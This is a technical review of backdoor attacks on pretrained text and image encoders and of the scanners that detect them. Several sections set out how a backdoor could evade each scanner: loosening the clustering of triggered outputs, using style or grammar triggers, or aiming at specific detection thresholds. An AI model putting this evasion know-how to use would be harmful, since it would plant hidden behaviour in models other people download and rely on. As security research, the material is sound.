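# Adaptive attacks that evade backdoor scanning of pretrained encoders

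## How a backdoor is planted in a pretrained encoder

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of several hundred numbers, called a vector, that represents the input's content. Inputs with similar content tend to get similar vectors, so the vectors are a convenient starting point for other systems. For example, a company that wants a spam filter can take an existing text encoder, add a small classifier that uses its vectors as input, and train the result on a few thousand labelled emails. BERT and RoBERTa are widely used text encoders. CLIP, from OpenAI, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder.

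A backdoor in an encoder is hidden behaviour trained into it. The encoder works normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it produce an output the attacker chose. Since many task models can be built on one encoder, a single backdoor can affect all of them. Researchers have therefore written scanners, which are programs that inspect a whole encoder and flag it if it seems to contain a backdoor. Other researchers, and sometimes the same ones, have built backdoors meant to evade those scanners. This work began with a handful of attacks published in 2021 and 2022.

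### Downloading an encoder and building on it

Training an encoder needs no human labels, because a text encoder can learn by guessing blanked-out words, and an image encoder can learn by giving similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. But it takes a great deal of data and computing power. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. So most people download a finished encoder, often from HuggingFace, a public hub where anyone can upload a model. The hub held more than 60,000 models when Wei, Meng and colleagues wrote *LMSanitator* (2023), and they thought it impractical for the maintainers to review the security of each one.

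The user then turns the encoder into a task model. In fine-tuning, the user adds a classifier with random starting weights on top of the encoder and trains both on their own data. Alternatively, the user can freeze the encoder and train only the parts added to it. For images, these can be a small classifier that takes the encoder's output vectors. For text, they can be a set of extra input vectors, a technique called prompt-tuning. An image encoder with a matching text encoder can also classify images without further training, by comparing an image's vector with the vectors of captions that name each class and picking the closest.

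Fine-tuning an encoder, rather than freezing it, can weaken a backdoor. Wei and colleagues planted a backdoor in RoBERTa and built news classifiers on it, with the encoder either frozen or fine-tuned. As the training set grew, the attack became less effective on the fine-tuned model but stayed strong on the frozen one.

### The threat model

The attacker controls the encoder's weights when it is released. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes two possible attackers: a provider that poisons an encoder it trained, and an outsider who plants a backdoor in a clean encoder and republishes it. The outsider does not need much money. Wei and colleagues poisoned the smaller version of RoBERTa in under 25 minutes on one graphics card.

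In the threat model of *Patronus* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has no control over the fine-tuning or the system in which the finished model runs after releasing the encoder. Attackers on text encoders usually do not know the later task either, and have no training data for it, no list of its labels and no knowledge of the classifier's design. A backdoor planted under these conditions is task-agnostic.

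The attacker can still send inputs to the finished system and see its outputs. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an email provider that downloads a poisoned encoder and fine-tunes it to detect spam. The attacker sends test messages to learn which trigger yields the label "not spam", then puts that trigger in every later message.

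The defender has full access to the encoder's weights and a little clean data, which for Wei and colleagues is 2,000 ordinary sentences. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a defender of image encoders has little or none of the original training data. The defender does not know the triggers or the outputs that the attacker chose, and has no labels. The lack of labels is a handicap because older scanners, built for classifiers, take each label in turn and search for a small change to the input that makes the classifier output it.

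### The two-part objective

A usable backdoor has to do two things: respond to the trigger, and leave everything else alone so that nobody notices. The task-agnostic attacks on text turn these two requirements into two losses (quantities that training tries to make small) and minimise their weighted sum. In the notation of Wei and colleagues, lightly simplified, the attacker looks for weights θ that solve

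$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_e \, \mathbb{E}_{x^*}\big[L_e(f(x^*;\theta),\, v)\big] \;+\; \lambda_u \, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_u(f(x;\theta))\big]$$

Here f is the encoder, x is a clean input, x* is an input that carries the trigger, and v is the target vector, which the attacker picks beforehand. The effectiveness loss L_e grows with the distance between the encoder's output for x* and v. The utility loss L_u grows when the encoder handles clean inputs badly. The two λ's set the balance between these losses. With several triggers, each gets its own target vector, and the effectiveness term covers all of them. Without the utility term, the outputs for clean text would also drift to the target vector, as Shen and colleagues observe.

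NeuBA, the neuron-level backdoor attack that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) presented in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, uses the simplest method. It continues ordinary pretraining but adds a backdoor loss to the pretraining loss. The pretraining loss still trains the encoder to predict masked words in clean text, while the backdoor loss penalises the squared difference between the encoder's output on triggered text and the target vector.

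Shen and colleagues' attack, POR (short for "predefined output representation"), starts with two copies of a clean BERT and freezes one as a reference. On clean text, training keeps every vector from the trainable copy close to the corresponding vector from the frozen copy. Classifiers normally read the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. On triggered text, training pulls that vector to the target and keeps all the others close to the reference. The attack measures all of these distances by mean squared difference.

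BToP (Backdoor Triggers on Prompt-based Learning) targets a different type of classifier, based on prompts. The user puts a film review in a template with a blank, such as "It was a … movie", and reads the label off the word the model predicts for the blank. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) therefore train the model to bring the vector at the blank close to the target vector when the text contains the trigger. They measure the gap between the two vectors as Euclidean distance, and use the word-guessing loss for clean text.

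Some utility terms are stricter than others. Word-guessing only requires the encoder to stay good at guessing words, whereas POR's reference copy requires it to keep each vector where it was. The stricter term seems to preserve accuracy better. Wei and colleagues tested poisoned encoders on judging whether one sentence follows from another. With RoBERTa-base, accuracy was 76.9% for the clean encoder, 75.5% after POR and 70.2% after NeuBA, and NeuBA also scored below POR on the other three encoders they tried. They guess that some clean sentences trigger NeuBA's backdoor. However, the test has only 277 examples, and on two of the four encoders the gap was under one percentage point.

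### From trigger word to wrong label

Shen and colleagues give an example from a classifier that labels product reviews as positive or negative. A review praising a Harry Potter book gets an ordinary vector, beginning −0.89, −0.37, and the label "positive". When "Don Quixote", the trigger, replaces the title, every entry in the vector becomes 1.00 and the label changes to "negative", although the review still praises the book.

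The classifier works normally, and the user may have trained it on clean reviews. In the simplest case, it computes a score for each label as Wv + b, where v is the vector it receives from the encoder and W and b are learned from the user's data. If it receives the same v, it returns the same label, whatever else the sentence contains.

Fine-tuning and long texts can both weaken a backdoor. Fine-tuning may break the link between the trigger and its vector. Zhang and colleagues chose rare symbols and word fragments as triggers, reasoning that fine-tuning would do little to change the encoder's response to inputs absent from the training data. To check, they compared groups of triggers by how closely they resembled words in the fine-tuning data. Triggers that occurred in the data did much worse than the rest, with an average success rate below 20% on a spam task. Even if the backdoor survives,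 fine-tuning shifts the encoder's outputs, so the trigger's vector moves a little, as Zhao and colleagues stress. Long texts can also dilute a trigger. With uncommon words such as "serendipity" as triggers, Shen and colleagues needed on average 2.4 insertions to change the classification of an Amazon review and 1.9 for a tweet.

The second problem is that nobody can predict which label a target vector will produce. W and b do not exist yet when the attacker releases the encoder, and they depend on the user's data and the random starting weights. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same poisoned BERT with different random seeds and found that the same trigger could produce different labels.

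Attackers plant several triggers and spread out their target vectors, hoping that each label gets at least one. In a task with two labels, if a vector v leads to one label, the best bet for the other is −v, because it reverses the part of the score that depends on the vector and leaves only the bias b unchanged. For more labels, Shen and colleagues tried two layouts. POR-1 uses nine vectors that go in steps from all −1 to all +1. POR-2 divides the vector into three blocks and fills each with +1 or −1, which gives eight combinations. They chose these numbers after finding that existing text classification datasets have fewer than eight classes on average. BToP plants six vectors, any two of which are either perpendicular or opposite, and NeuBA also uses six triggers.

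Over ten rounds of poisoning and fine-tuning, triggers using POR-2's corners reached on average 95% of the labels in a four-class news task, against 75% for POR-1's steps. With nine classes the figures were 68% and 46%, and doubling the number of triggers raised them to 82% and 58%. Triggers with spread-out vectors can still land on the same class. All six did so in two of three tasks when Zhang and colleagues attacked a version of the image network VGGNet that uses batch normalisation (a common way to stabilise training). These attacks all use vectors fixed by hand, while later ones, such as the attack in *UOR* (2023), learn them.

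### BadEncoder, the image counterpart

Jia and colleagues applied the idea to image encoders, but their attacker picks the later task and the wrong label in advance. To make a classifier label images as trucks, the attacker finds a photograph of a truck, the reference image, and uses its vector as the target. The loss has three terms. The first pulls the vectors of triggered images towards that of the reference image, the second keeps the reference image's vector where the clean encoder had put it, and the third does the same for clean images in general. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. On a ten-class task, the classifier labelled 99.73% of triggered images as trucks, compared with 10.38% when the encoder was clean, and accuracy on normal images did not suffer. Without the second term, the success rate fell to 59%, because the classifier may then no longer recognise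 the truck in the reference image.

### Full and partial collapse

Because these attacks send every triggered input to one vector, inputs that used to be far apart end up together. This side effect is called representation collapse, and encoder scanners mostly look for it. Feng and colleagues measured it on 1,024 random images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. The trigger raised the average similarity between images from 0.24 to 0.99 in an encoder with a backdoor, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one. Wei and colleagues found the same effect in text when they put one trigger into 200 assorted sentences, whose scattered vectors then gathered at a single point. Zhao and colleagues show that when BERT has several triggers, each forms its own tight cluster.

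A backdoor does not need a collapse this extreme, because the classifier only has to put the triggered vectors on the wrong side of a boundary, and the region on that side may be large. In partial collapse, triggered inputs move towards a common region but stay spread out, or stay close to clean inputs. The image attack DRUPE aims for both by dispersing the poisoned samples and blending them into the clean distribution, according to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025). INACTIVE, the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024), keeps triggered inputs close to clean ones. On a score of how far each input deviates from normal, its triggered images largely overlapped with clean images, while BadEncoder's stood well apart.

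### What the measures count

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the finished task model makes the error the attacker wants. The measurement differs between papers. Jia and colleagues count only predictions of the attacker's chosen class. Zhang and colleagues compute a separate rate for each label, using the inputs that do not belong to it. Xu and colleagues take the inputs that the model had classified correctly, try all six triggers on each, and count a success if any trigger changes the answer. Wei and colleagues also try each trigger in turn and count any wrong label as a success.

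The last rule is lenient. Xu and colleagues report an average success rate of 99.5% for BToP, and there is no reason to doubt that the attack is strong. But when they tried three random five-word strings in turn on models built on a clean encoder, 33% of the correct answers on one sentiment task changed. A success rate of 30% or 40% under this rule may therefore reflect ordinary brittleness rather than a backdoor, and percentages from two papers are comparable only if both papers count successes the same way.

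Targetability is how reliably a trigger produces one particular label. Wei and colleagues measure it by giving the task model the trigger alone, noting the label, and then checking how often the trigger produces that label in real sentences. The measure adds little when there are only two labels, because every error is then the intended one. With five labels, it distinguishes an attacker who can turn a one-star review into a five-star one from an attacker who can only cause mistakes. A success rate that counts any error as a success can stay high while targetability drops.

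The basic measure of a scanner is its detection rate, which some papers call recall: the share of backdoored encoders that it flags. The false alarm rate matters too, because a scanner that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. When Wei and colleagues ran their scanner, LMSanitator, on RoBERTa-base, it flagged all 60 encoders poisoned with POR or NeuBA and raised 9 false alarms in 60 checks of clean ones. A scanner needs to find only one trigger to flag an encoder, but a user who wants to keep the encoder and filter its inputs needs all of them. In a longer search of 42 poisoned encoders, LMSanitator recovered 239 of the 252 target vectors.

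### Escaping by accident and by design

A backdoor can evade a scanner without being designed to. PICCOLO, a scanner from 2022, reconstructs trigger words by working backwards from a classifier's labels. Wei and colleagues ran it on twelve encoders with POR backdoors, after adding a news classifier to each and leaving out one PICCOLO step that does not suit this kind of backdoor. It found none of the true triggers. POR dates from 2021, so it cannot have been designed to evade PICCOLO. The scanner missed the triggers because it looks for a link between trigger and label, while POR links the trigger to a vector.

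An adaptive attacker knows how the scanner works and builds the backdoor to escape it. Wei and colleagues designed such an attack against their own scanner, LMSanitator, which relies on triggered outputs gathering at one point. They extended the two-part objective with a third term that pushes those outputs apart.

The distinction affects how to interpret a detection rate. POR, NeuBA, BToP and BadEncoder all appeared before LMSanitator and the encoder scanner of Feng and colleagues, both published in 2023. Detecting these attacks shows that a scanner can find a collapse that nobody tried to hide from it.

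## What encoder scanners measure

Four scanners search encoders for this kind of collapse. LMSanitator and Patronus scan text encoders, DECREE scans image encoders, and AMDET scans the text encoders of vision-language models such as CLIP. All four use trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a change to the input that would activate a suspected backdoor.

An encoder scanner has no label or known target vector to optimise towards, so it optimises for a property that any backdoor's output should have. Each of the four scanners uses a slightly different property. An attacker who can build a working backdoor without that property can evade the scanner.

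### Why older scanners miss these backdoors

A defender could try to overcome the lack of labels by training a classifier on the suspect encoder and scanning the classifier instead. Feng and colleagues tested this on an encoder whose backdoor sent triggered images to the vector of a picture of the digit one. They built three classifiers on it, for house numbers, everyday objects and traffic signs, and scanned each with Neural Cleanse, a classifier scanner from 2019 that flags any model with an anomaly score above 2. The house-number classifier scored 2.18. The other two scored 1.23 and 1.49 and passed, because the attacker's target did not occur in their data. To catch the backdoor this way, a defender would have to guess which task the attacker was targeting and have data for it. When users classify images by comparing them with captions, there is no classifier to scan.

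Text adds a second difficulty because words can't be changed gradually. An image scanner can make a pixel slightly brighter and test whether that helps, but there is no word a small step from "cat" towards "dog". The encoder does convert each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which an optimiser can adjust freely. But the adjusted embedding usually matches no real word, so a scanner can't use it to name the trigger.

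PICCOLO replaces the word-lookup step with an equivalent calculation on probabilities, and optimises how likely each word is to belong to the trigger. This adds layers in front of the encoder, and a deeper network is harder to optimise through. Wei and colleagues plotted PICCOLO's loss around a correct trigger. For an ordinary backdoor, which is tied to a label, the correct trigger lay in a broad basin that a search could reach from a distance. For a POR backdoor, the basin was small and surrounded by peaks. This fits PICCOLO's failure on POR encoders, where only 8 of its 240 searches converged, and those eight found words that merely happened to fool the classifier.

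### LMSanitator: searching for the output vector

When a trigger is hard to recover, the output vector it produces may be easier to find. LMSanitator searches for that vector by optimising embeddings directly. The embeddings need not match real words, because the scanner uses only the output they produce. The method also needs no extra layers.

Wei and colleagues based the search on two regularities in poisoned encoders. One is the collapse, and the other is how far a trigger moves the encoder's output for a sentence. They tested the second by inserting either a trigger or one of 200 random words into a single film-review sentence. The random words hardly moved the output, while the triggers moved it far.

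The scan begins with two copies of the suspect encoder, both frozen. One copy receives ordinary sentences. The other receives the same sentences with a soft prompt, a run of seven trainable embeddings, inserted at a random position. Only the soft prompt changes during the search, which minimises

$$L \;=\; \lambda_D L_D + \lambda_{div} L_{div} + \lambda_P L_P$$

The distance loss L_D is the negative of the mean squared difference between the two copies' outputs, so it falls as the soft prompt pushes sentences away from their usual vectors. The diversity loss L_div falls as the outputs for different sentences become alike. To compute it, the scanner measures the Shannon entropy of each entry of the output vector across a batch of 32 sentences, which is highest when all the values are equal. The path loss L_P rises when the output comes close to a vector that the scanner has already found,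 which steers later searches towards other backdoors in the same encoder. On one BERT encoder, the search without this term found two distinct target vectors in 1,000 attempts, while the full version found three in 53 attempts.

One search is rarely enough, because most of the loss surface is too flat to guide the optimiser. When Wei and colleagues planted a single target vector in the larger version of RoBERTa, the search converged about once in 20 attempts. LMSanitator therefore repeats the search, each time starting the soft prompt from a different stretch of the encoder's vocabulary. It begins with large steps and cuts them to a hundredth of their size once the gradient becomes steep, a sign that the search has reached the edge of a basin. An attempt that moves the outputs far enough yields a candidate vector. LMSanitator makes 30 attempts to test whether an encoder is clean and 1,000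 to search for every target vector.

Some candidates are false positives. A soft prompt with extreme values can produce odd outputs in any encoder, so the filter discards candidates whose values fall outside the range of the encoder's real embeddings. It also discards candidates that push sentences far away without bringing them together, which happens in clean encoders too. The cut-off for this second check is strict, since it requires an entropy of roughly 3.446 and the maximum for 32 values is ln 32, or about 3.466. LMSanitator flags the encoder if any candidate survives.

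This procedure classified 92.8% of 960 models correctly. It missed 40 of the 480 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 29 of the 480 clean ones. Accuracy ranged from 98.0% on the smaller BERT to 85.4% on the larger RoBERTa, where LMSanitator missed 11 of 30 NeuBA backdoors. Before the test, Wei and colleagues had adjusted the thresholds for each architecture on five encoders that they had poisoned with BToP, one of the attacks in the test. A defender facing an unfamiliar attack would not have examples of it for adjusting the thresholds.

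The assumption most open to attack is that triggered outputs cluster tightly. If they scatter, the diversity loss stays high and the filter discards the candidate, even when the soft prompt has activated the backdoor. The cluster must also lie far from ordinary outputs, or the distance loss won't steer the search toward it. LMSanitator has a looser requirement for the trigger, since any short run of embeddings that activates the backdoor is enough. Words and phrases meet this requirement, but a sentence structure or writing style may not, because it is spread over the whole text. The defender also has to inspect the vector that the attacker poisoned, so Wei and colleagues ran separate tests for the marker at the start of the text, the blank in a prompt, and ordinary words.

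### Patronus: searching for the words after all

Patronus searches for trigger words, which PICCOLO failed to find. Zhao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning shifts the encoder's outputs, so a list of target vectors goes out of date, while the trigger words stay the same. This is a good reason to prefer words when filtering the inputs of a fine-tuned model. It matters less when deciding whether a freshly downloaded encoder is safe, because that scan takes place before any fine-tuning.

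The search has three aims, which Zhao and colleagues derive from comparing clean and poisoned encoders:

- **Shift from clean.** A trigger should move a sentence far from its usual vector. In a clean BERT, the cosine similarity between sentences with and without the trigger was 0.97. In a backdoored BERT it was 0.08.
- **Similarity within a trigger.** Different sentences should become alike when they carry the same trigger. Their similarity was 0.65 in the clean encoder and 0.99 in the backdoored one.
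- **Separation between triggers.** The same sentence should land in different places when it carries different triggers.

The main text of the paper multiplies the first two terms and divides by the third. As a quantity to minimise, that fraction is puzzling, since it would reward low similarity within a trigger, the opposite of the stated aim. The appendix gives a contrastive loss that does pull in the right directions:

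$$L \;=\; \sum_{i} \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot v_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(v_i \cdot v_a/\tau)}$$

To use this loss, Patronus copies its clean sentences once for each candidate trigger and inserts the trigger into that copy. The clean sentences form one group and each copy forms another. In the formula, v_i is the encoder's vector for sample i, P(i) contains the other samples in the same group, A(i) contains all the other samples, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between near and far vectors. The loss is low when each sample resembles its own group and differs from the rest, so a low loss meets all three aims. By default, Patronus searches for eight triggers together.

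Minimising this loss means swapping words, and trying every word in the vocabulary would take too long. Patronus estimates the effect of a swap from the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in the current word's embedding. For a replacement word w, the estimate is

$$(e_w - e_{t_k})^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_{t_k}} L$$

where e_w and e_{t_k} are the embeddings of the new word and of the current candidate. The scanner shortlists the five most promising words, runs the encoder to get their true losses, and carries forward the three best combinations of triggers. This borrows from HotFlip, a 2018 method for attacking text classifiers. After each round, Patronus removes the triggers it has found from the vocabulary and searches again.

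Long trigger words are harder to search for because BERT splits a word like "pulchritude" into four fragments, and swapping fragments one by one produces gibberish. For these triggers, the scanner chooses from a list of 7,000 whole words, each stored as a sequence of up to six fragments.

Patronus then verifies each candidate word using two thresholds. It inserts the word into clean sentences and calculates S₁, the similarity between sentences with and without the word, and S₂, the similarity between different sentences that contain it. The word counts as a trigger if S₁ is below 0.4 and S₂ is above 0.9. Verification doesn't use the third aim, which requires several triggers to compare. Zhao and colleagues chose the thresholds by plotting real triggers against ordinary words, and the two thresholds together classified 98.7% of a mixed test set correctly.

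Patronus flagged 435 of 436 backdoored encoders, but the test included no clean encoders, so it did not measure the false alarm rate. With five rounds of searching, Patronus found 99% to 100% of single-token triggers, depending on the attack, but only 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers. A token is the unit of text an encoder reads, either a word or a fragment of one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that splitting a word spreads the backdoor over several combinations of fragments, which blurs the gradient.

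They also report that Patronus recovered more triggers than LMSanitator, and faster. However, to compare the two, they had rebuilt LMSanitator to search for words, which removed the feature that made it converge. The comparison therefore shows that Patronus has the better word search, but not which scanner is better at judging an encoder.

Patronus can only return words in its vocabulary, so an attacker could evade it with a trigger made of grammar or style. A combination of ordinary words might also go unnoticed if each word is harmless alone. An attacker could also exploit the verification thresholds. A backdoor fails the first check if the similarity between a sentence's clean and triggered vectors is 0.5, and fails the second if the similarity among its triggered sentences is 0.85, although a classifier might still put all the triggered sentences on the wrong side of its boundary. Patronus's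 search also relies on different triggers producing different vectors, as they do in attacks that spread out their target vectors.

### DECREE: searching for the smallest patch

Pixels vary continuously, so an image scanner can search for the trigger directly. The search still needs an objective, and Feng and colleagues base theirs on the fact that a large enough change will make an encoder produce similar embeddings for any set of images. A patch that covers the whole image does this by making all the images identical, but a small patch is enough if the encoder is backdoored.

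DECREE, their scanner, starts from a random patch described by two sets of numbers: a pattern t, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which holds the extent to which the patch replaces each pixel. In a slightly rearranged notation, an image x with the patch becomes

$$x' \;=\; (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot t$$

The scanner stamps the patch on a batch of unrelated images, runs them through the encoder, and computes the average cosine similarity over all pairs of output vectors. It then looks for the smallest patch that keeps this average above 0.99:

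$$\min_{m,\,t}\; \|m\|_1 \quad \text{subject to average similarity} > 0.99$$

where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries. Nothing in this problem mentions a label or a target vector. The vectors may gather anywhere, as long as they gather.

To compare encoders that take images of different sizes, DECREE divides the size of the recovered patch by the maximum possible for that encoder's input, and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. The recovered patch tends to be smaller than the attacker's because the encoder learns to respond to only part of the trigger. A white square covering 9.8% of the image scored 0.037, and one covering 19.1% scored 0.049. Feng and colleagues therefore argue that 0.1 is a safe limit, since a trigger covering much more than a fifth of the image would be easy to see. In their tests, colour affected the score more than size did, with green and purple squares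 scoring about 0.08.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It detected 330 of the 333 that had backdoors and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean ones. A scan took under 20 seconds on small encoders and did not need the attacker's data. Scanning with 50 images gave almost the same score as scanning with 1,000, and images from a different dataset also worked. But Feng and colleagues had selected strong backdoors for the test. For attacks with an image as the target, they kept only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

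All three misses were CLIP encoders in which the attacker had tied the trigger to a set of captions containing the word "one", such as "a photo of a one", instead of to an image. Feng and colleagues think that several captions give the trigger several targets, so the triggered images cluster less tightly. Nobody had designed these backdoors to evade the scanner, but slightly looser clustering was apparently enough for it to miss them at the standard threshold, though a slightly higher threshold would have caught them.

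DECREE's threat model also assumes that the trigger is the same fixed patch in every image. Feng and colleagues tested the scanner on three newer attacks. It caught CorruptEncoder, which uses a patch, with a score of about 0.08, but missed CTRL, which spreads its trigger over the whole image, with a score of about 0.23. SSLBackdoor scored about the same as CTRL, but that attack worked on fewer than 10% of triggered images, so the encoder may have had little collapse to detect.

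When they gave BadEncoder two whole-image triggers borrowed from attacks on classifiers, the success rate fell from 99.7% to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. They concluded that subtle triggers can hardly work on encoders. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that these two triggers fail if an attacker uses them unchanged in BadEncoder's training.

### AMDET: comparing the tokens within a sentence

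CLIP's text encoder helps classify images, retrieve them and, in some image generators, turn a prompt into a picture. People fine-tune such encoders and share them online. DECREE cannot check them for text triggers, but AMDET is meant to. AMDET mainly examines the vectors within a single sentence, whereas the other scanners compare the outputs for different inputs.

A text encoder produces a vector for every token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, found that a trigger makes these vectors resemble one another, an effect they call feature assimilation. They measure it as the average similarity over all pairs of the sentence's N token vectors x₁ to x_N:

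$$\mathrm{Sim}_X \;=\; \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

The 375 triggered sentences typically reached about 0.8, and the 375 clean sentences were clearly lower. The pattern held for CLIP and two related models, SigLIP and LongCLIP.

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to attention, the mechanism through which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens. In clean sentences, most attention goes to the marker at the start of the text. In triggered sentences, it moves to the trigger, so every vector takes in the same content. As they trained a backdoor, attention shifted and the vectors grew more similar at the same time. Their proof assumes that attention is more concentrated in triggered sentences. It shows why assimilation follows from that concentration, but not that every backdoor must cause the concentration.

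The scan inserts one trainable embedding directly after the start marker in each of 4,000 ordinary texts and adjusts it to reduce three losses. The assimilation loss falls as the tokens of a sentence become more similar to each other. The deviation loss falls as the sentence's output moves away from its usual vector. For the anchor loss, the scanner feeds the same input to a second encoder that the defender trusts, such as OpenAI's original CLIP, and the loss falls as the two encoders' outputs diverge. Without the anchor loss, AMDET caught no backdoors in a test on CLIP, perhaps because the optimiser found embeddings that disturb the trusted encoder just as much.

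Like LMSanitator, AMDET does not need to recover a real word, and a single embedding can substitute for a long trigger. On CLIP, AMDET detected more than 90% of backdoored encoders at every trigger length tested, from 1 to 15 tokens.

Clean encoders, including OpenAI's CLIP, also contain embeddings that produce assimilation and a large shift, so relying on these two signs alone would cause many false alarms. AMDET adds a filter based on the loss landscape, the way the loss rises and falls around the embedding it found. The embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so the scanner picks two perpendicular directions and calculates the loss on a grid spanning them. At each interior point it estimates the Hessian, a small matrix of second derivatives whose two eigenvalues give the surface's curvature. Positive eigenvalues mean the surface curves upwards, like a bowl. Wang and colleagues found smooth,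 symmetric bowls around injected backdoors and irregular surfaces around natural ones.

Their explanation is that the attacker's training optimised the backdoor, so the recovered embedding sits at a true minimum, whereas nothing was optimised at that point in a clean encoder. This is only partly convincing, because the scanner runs an optimiser in both cases and a successful search should end near a minimum either way. The filter is better understood as relying on a pattern that held in these experiments and may not hold for a backdoor trained differently.

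AMDET flags an encoder when its embedding passes three tests on held-out texts:

- In at least 99% of the texts, the average similarity among tokens is above 0.8.
- In at least 95%, the cosine similarity between the output with the embedding and the output without it is below zero.
- At least 80% of the curvature values are positive.

Lowering the last threshold catches more backdoored encoders but causes more false alarms. In a test on CLIP, lowering it to 60% caught every backdoored encoder, but only 63% of the alarms were correct. Raising it to 90% increased that share to 78%, but the scanner missed about one backdoored encoder in ten.

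On 3,600 models, half of them backdoored, AMDET reached an F1 score of 89.90%. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with the detection rate, and is high only if both are. For SigLIP, every alarm was correct, but AMDET missed about a fifth of the backdoors. For CLIP, it caught about 91% of them with a precision of 87% to 88%. In separate threshold tests at the same settings, precision on CLIP was only 76%, so the false alarm rate seems less settled than it appears from the overall score. A scan took between five and six minutes on average.

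The scan's success depends largely on how the backdoor works inside the encoder. An attacker would evade detection if triggered sentences produced the wrong output without their tokens becoming alike, or if the output moved far enough to change a classification but not far enough to make the similarity negative. Wang and colleagues also consider only a fixed trigger that sends every text to the same target. A trigger based on sentence structure has no obvious token for attention to concentrate on. The defender also needs a clean, related encoder to serve as the anchor, which is easy to find for a fine-tuned CLIP but harder for an encoder trained from scratch.

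### The assumptions side by side

| Scanner | Quantity measured | Assumption about the trigger | Assumption about the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSanitator | How far a soft prompt moves the outputs, and how alike it makes them across sentences | A short run of inserted embeddings can activate the backdoor | Triggered outputs gather at one point, far from clean outputs |
| Patronus | Similarity between a sentence with and without a candidate word (below 0.4), and between different sentences with that word (above 0.9) | The trigger is a token or word in the search vocabulary | Each trigger has its own tight cluster, far from clean outputs |
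| DECREE | Normalised size of the smallest patch that raises the average similarity of images above 0.99 (below 0.1) | The trigger is a small patch that looks the same in every image | Triggered images have almost identical vectors |
| AMDET | Similarity among the tokens of a sentence, shift from the clean output, and curvature of the loss around the recovered embedding | The trigger is fixed, works in any text, and a single embedding can imitate it | Token vectors become alike, the output turns away from the clean one, and the backdoor sits in a smooth bowl |

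## Theoretical limits on hiding and on scanning

All four scanners assume that triggered inputs cluster tightly, so an attacker has a reason to loosen the cluster. But loosening it may also make the backdoor less reliable, since the classifier no longer receives the same vector each time. We can roughly estimate this loss of reliability with a short calculation. Since 2022, cryptographers have studied the separate problem of whether a better scanner could catch every backdoor without such assumptions.

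### The cost of spreading out the outputs

The following toy model is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the encoder maps each triggered input to

$$z = v + n$$

where v is the target vector and n is random noise, independent for each input and equally strong in every direction. Let r be the length of the noise divided by the length of v. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the noise in one output barely overlaps with v or with the noise in another. The cosine similarity between two triggered outputs is therefore about

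$$\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2+\|n\|^2} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

The user's classifier has two labels and no bias, and it picks a label by the sign of w·z, where w is a random direction. The intended label is the one v would get without noise. The score w·z is the sum of the attacker's signal, w·v, and the noise, w·n. Across random choices of w, the signal and the noise each follow a bell curve, with standard deviations s and r·s. For the median classifier, the signal is 0.67s from zero. The noise changes the label only if it has the opposite sign and is larger than that, so the chance of the intended label, or hit rate, is about Φ(0.67/r), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

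| Noise ratio r | Expected cosine between triggered outputs | Hit rate for the median classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

Guessing would give a hit rate of 0.50. At r = 1/3, the cosine is at Patronus's cut-off and well below the 0.99 that DECREE requires, yet the attacker loses only about two triggered inputs in a hundred. A scanner's optimiser might still find a variant of the trigger that clusters more tightly. The average hit rate over all classifiers is lower, about 0.90, because some of them hardly respond to v. At r = 2, the triggered outputs are about as similar to each other as those Feng and colleagues found for images without a trigger, and the attacker has lost most control.

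The trade-off is gradual, with no noise level at which the backdoor suddenly stops working, because the classifier uses only one direction of the vector. Projecting onto that direction shrinks the target vector and the noise by the same factor, so the number of dimensions cancels out and only r matters. When r is large, doubling it cuts the cosine to about a quarter but only halves the attacker's edge over guessing, so the similarity falls faster than the attacker's control.

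An attacker can recover some of the loss by planting several triggers. Suppose the attacker plants six perpendicular target vectors and the opposite of each, then sends test messages to find the trigger that works best for the desired label. For a typical classifier, the best trigger has a hit rate of about 0.95 at r = 1 and 0.79 at r = 2.

Knowing the task helps much more. If c is the cosine between the target vector and the classifier's direction w, and d is the number of dimensions, the hit rate is

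$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\sqrt{d}}{r}\right)$$

With 768 dimensions, the median random classifier has a c of only 0.024. An attacker who knows roughly what the classifier will detect, and can raise c to 0.1, increases the hit rate at r = 2 from 63% to 92%. BadEncoder's attacker, who picks the later task in advance, is in this position. Such an attacker loses little by spreading out the outputs.

The model's weakest assumption is that the noise is random. In a real encoder, triggered vectors differ partly because they still carry some of the input's content, and the user trains the classifier to respond to that content. If the vector for a triggered spam message still partly resembles spam, the classifier is more likely to choose the correct label, and the hit rate will be lower than in the table.

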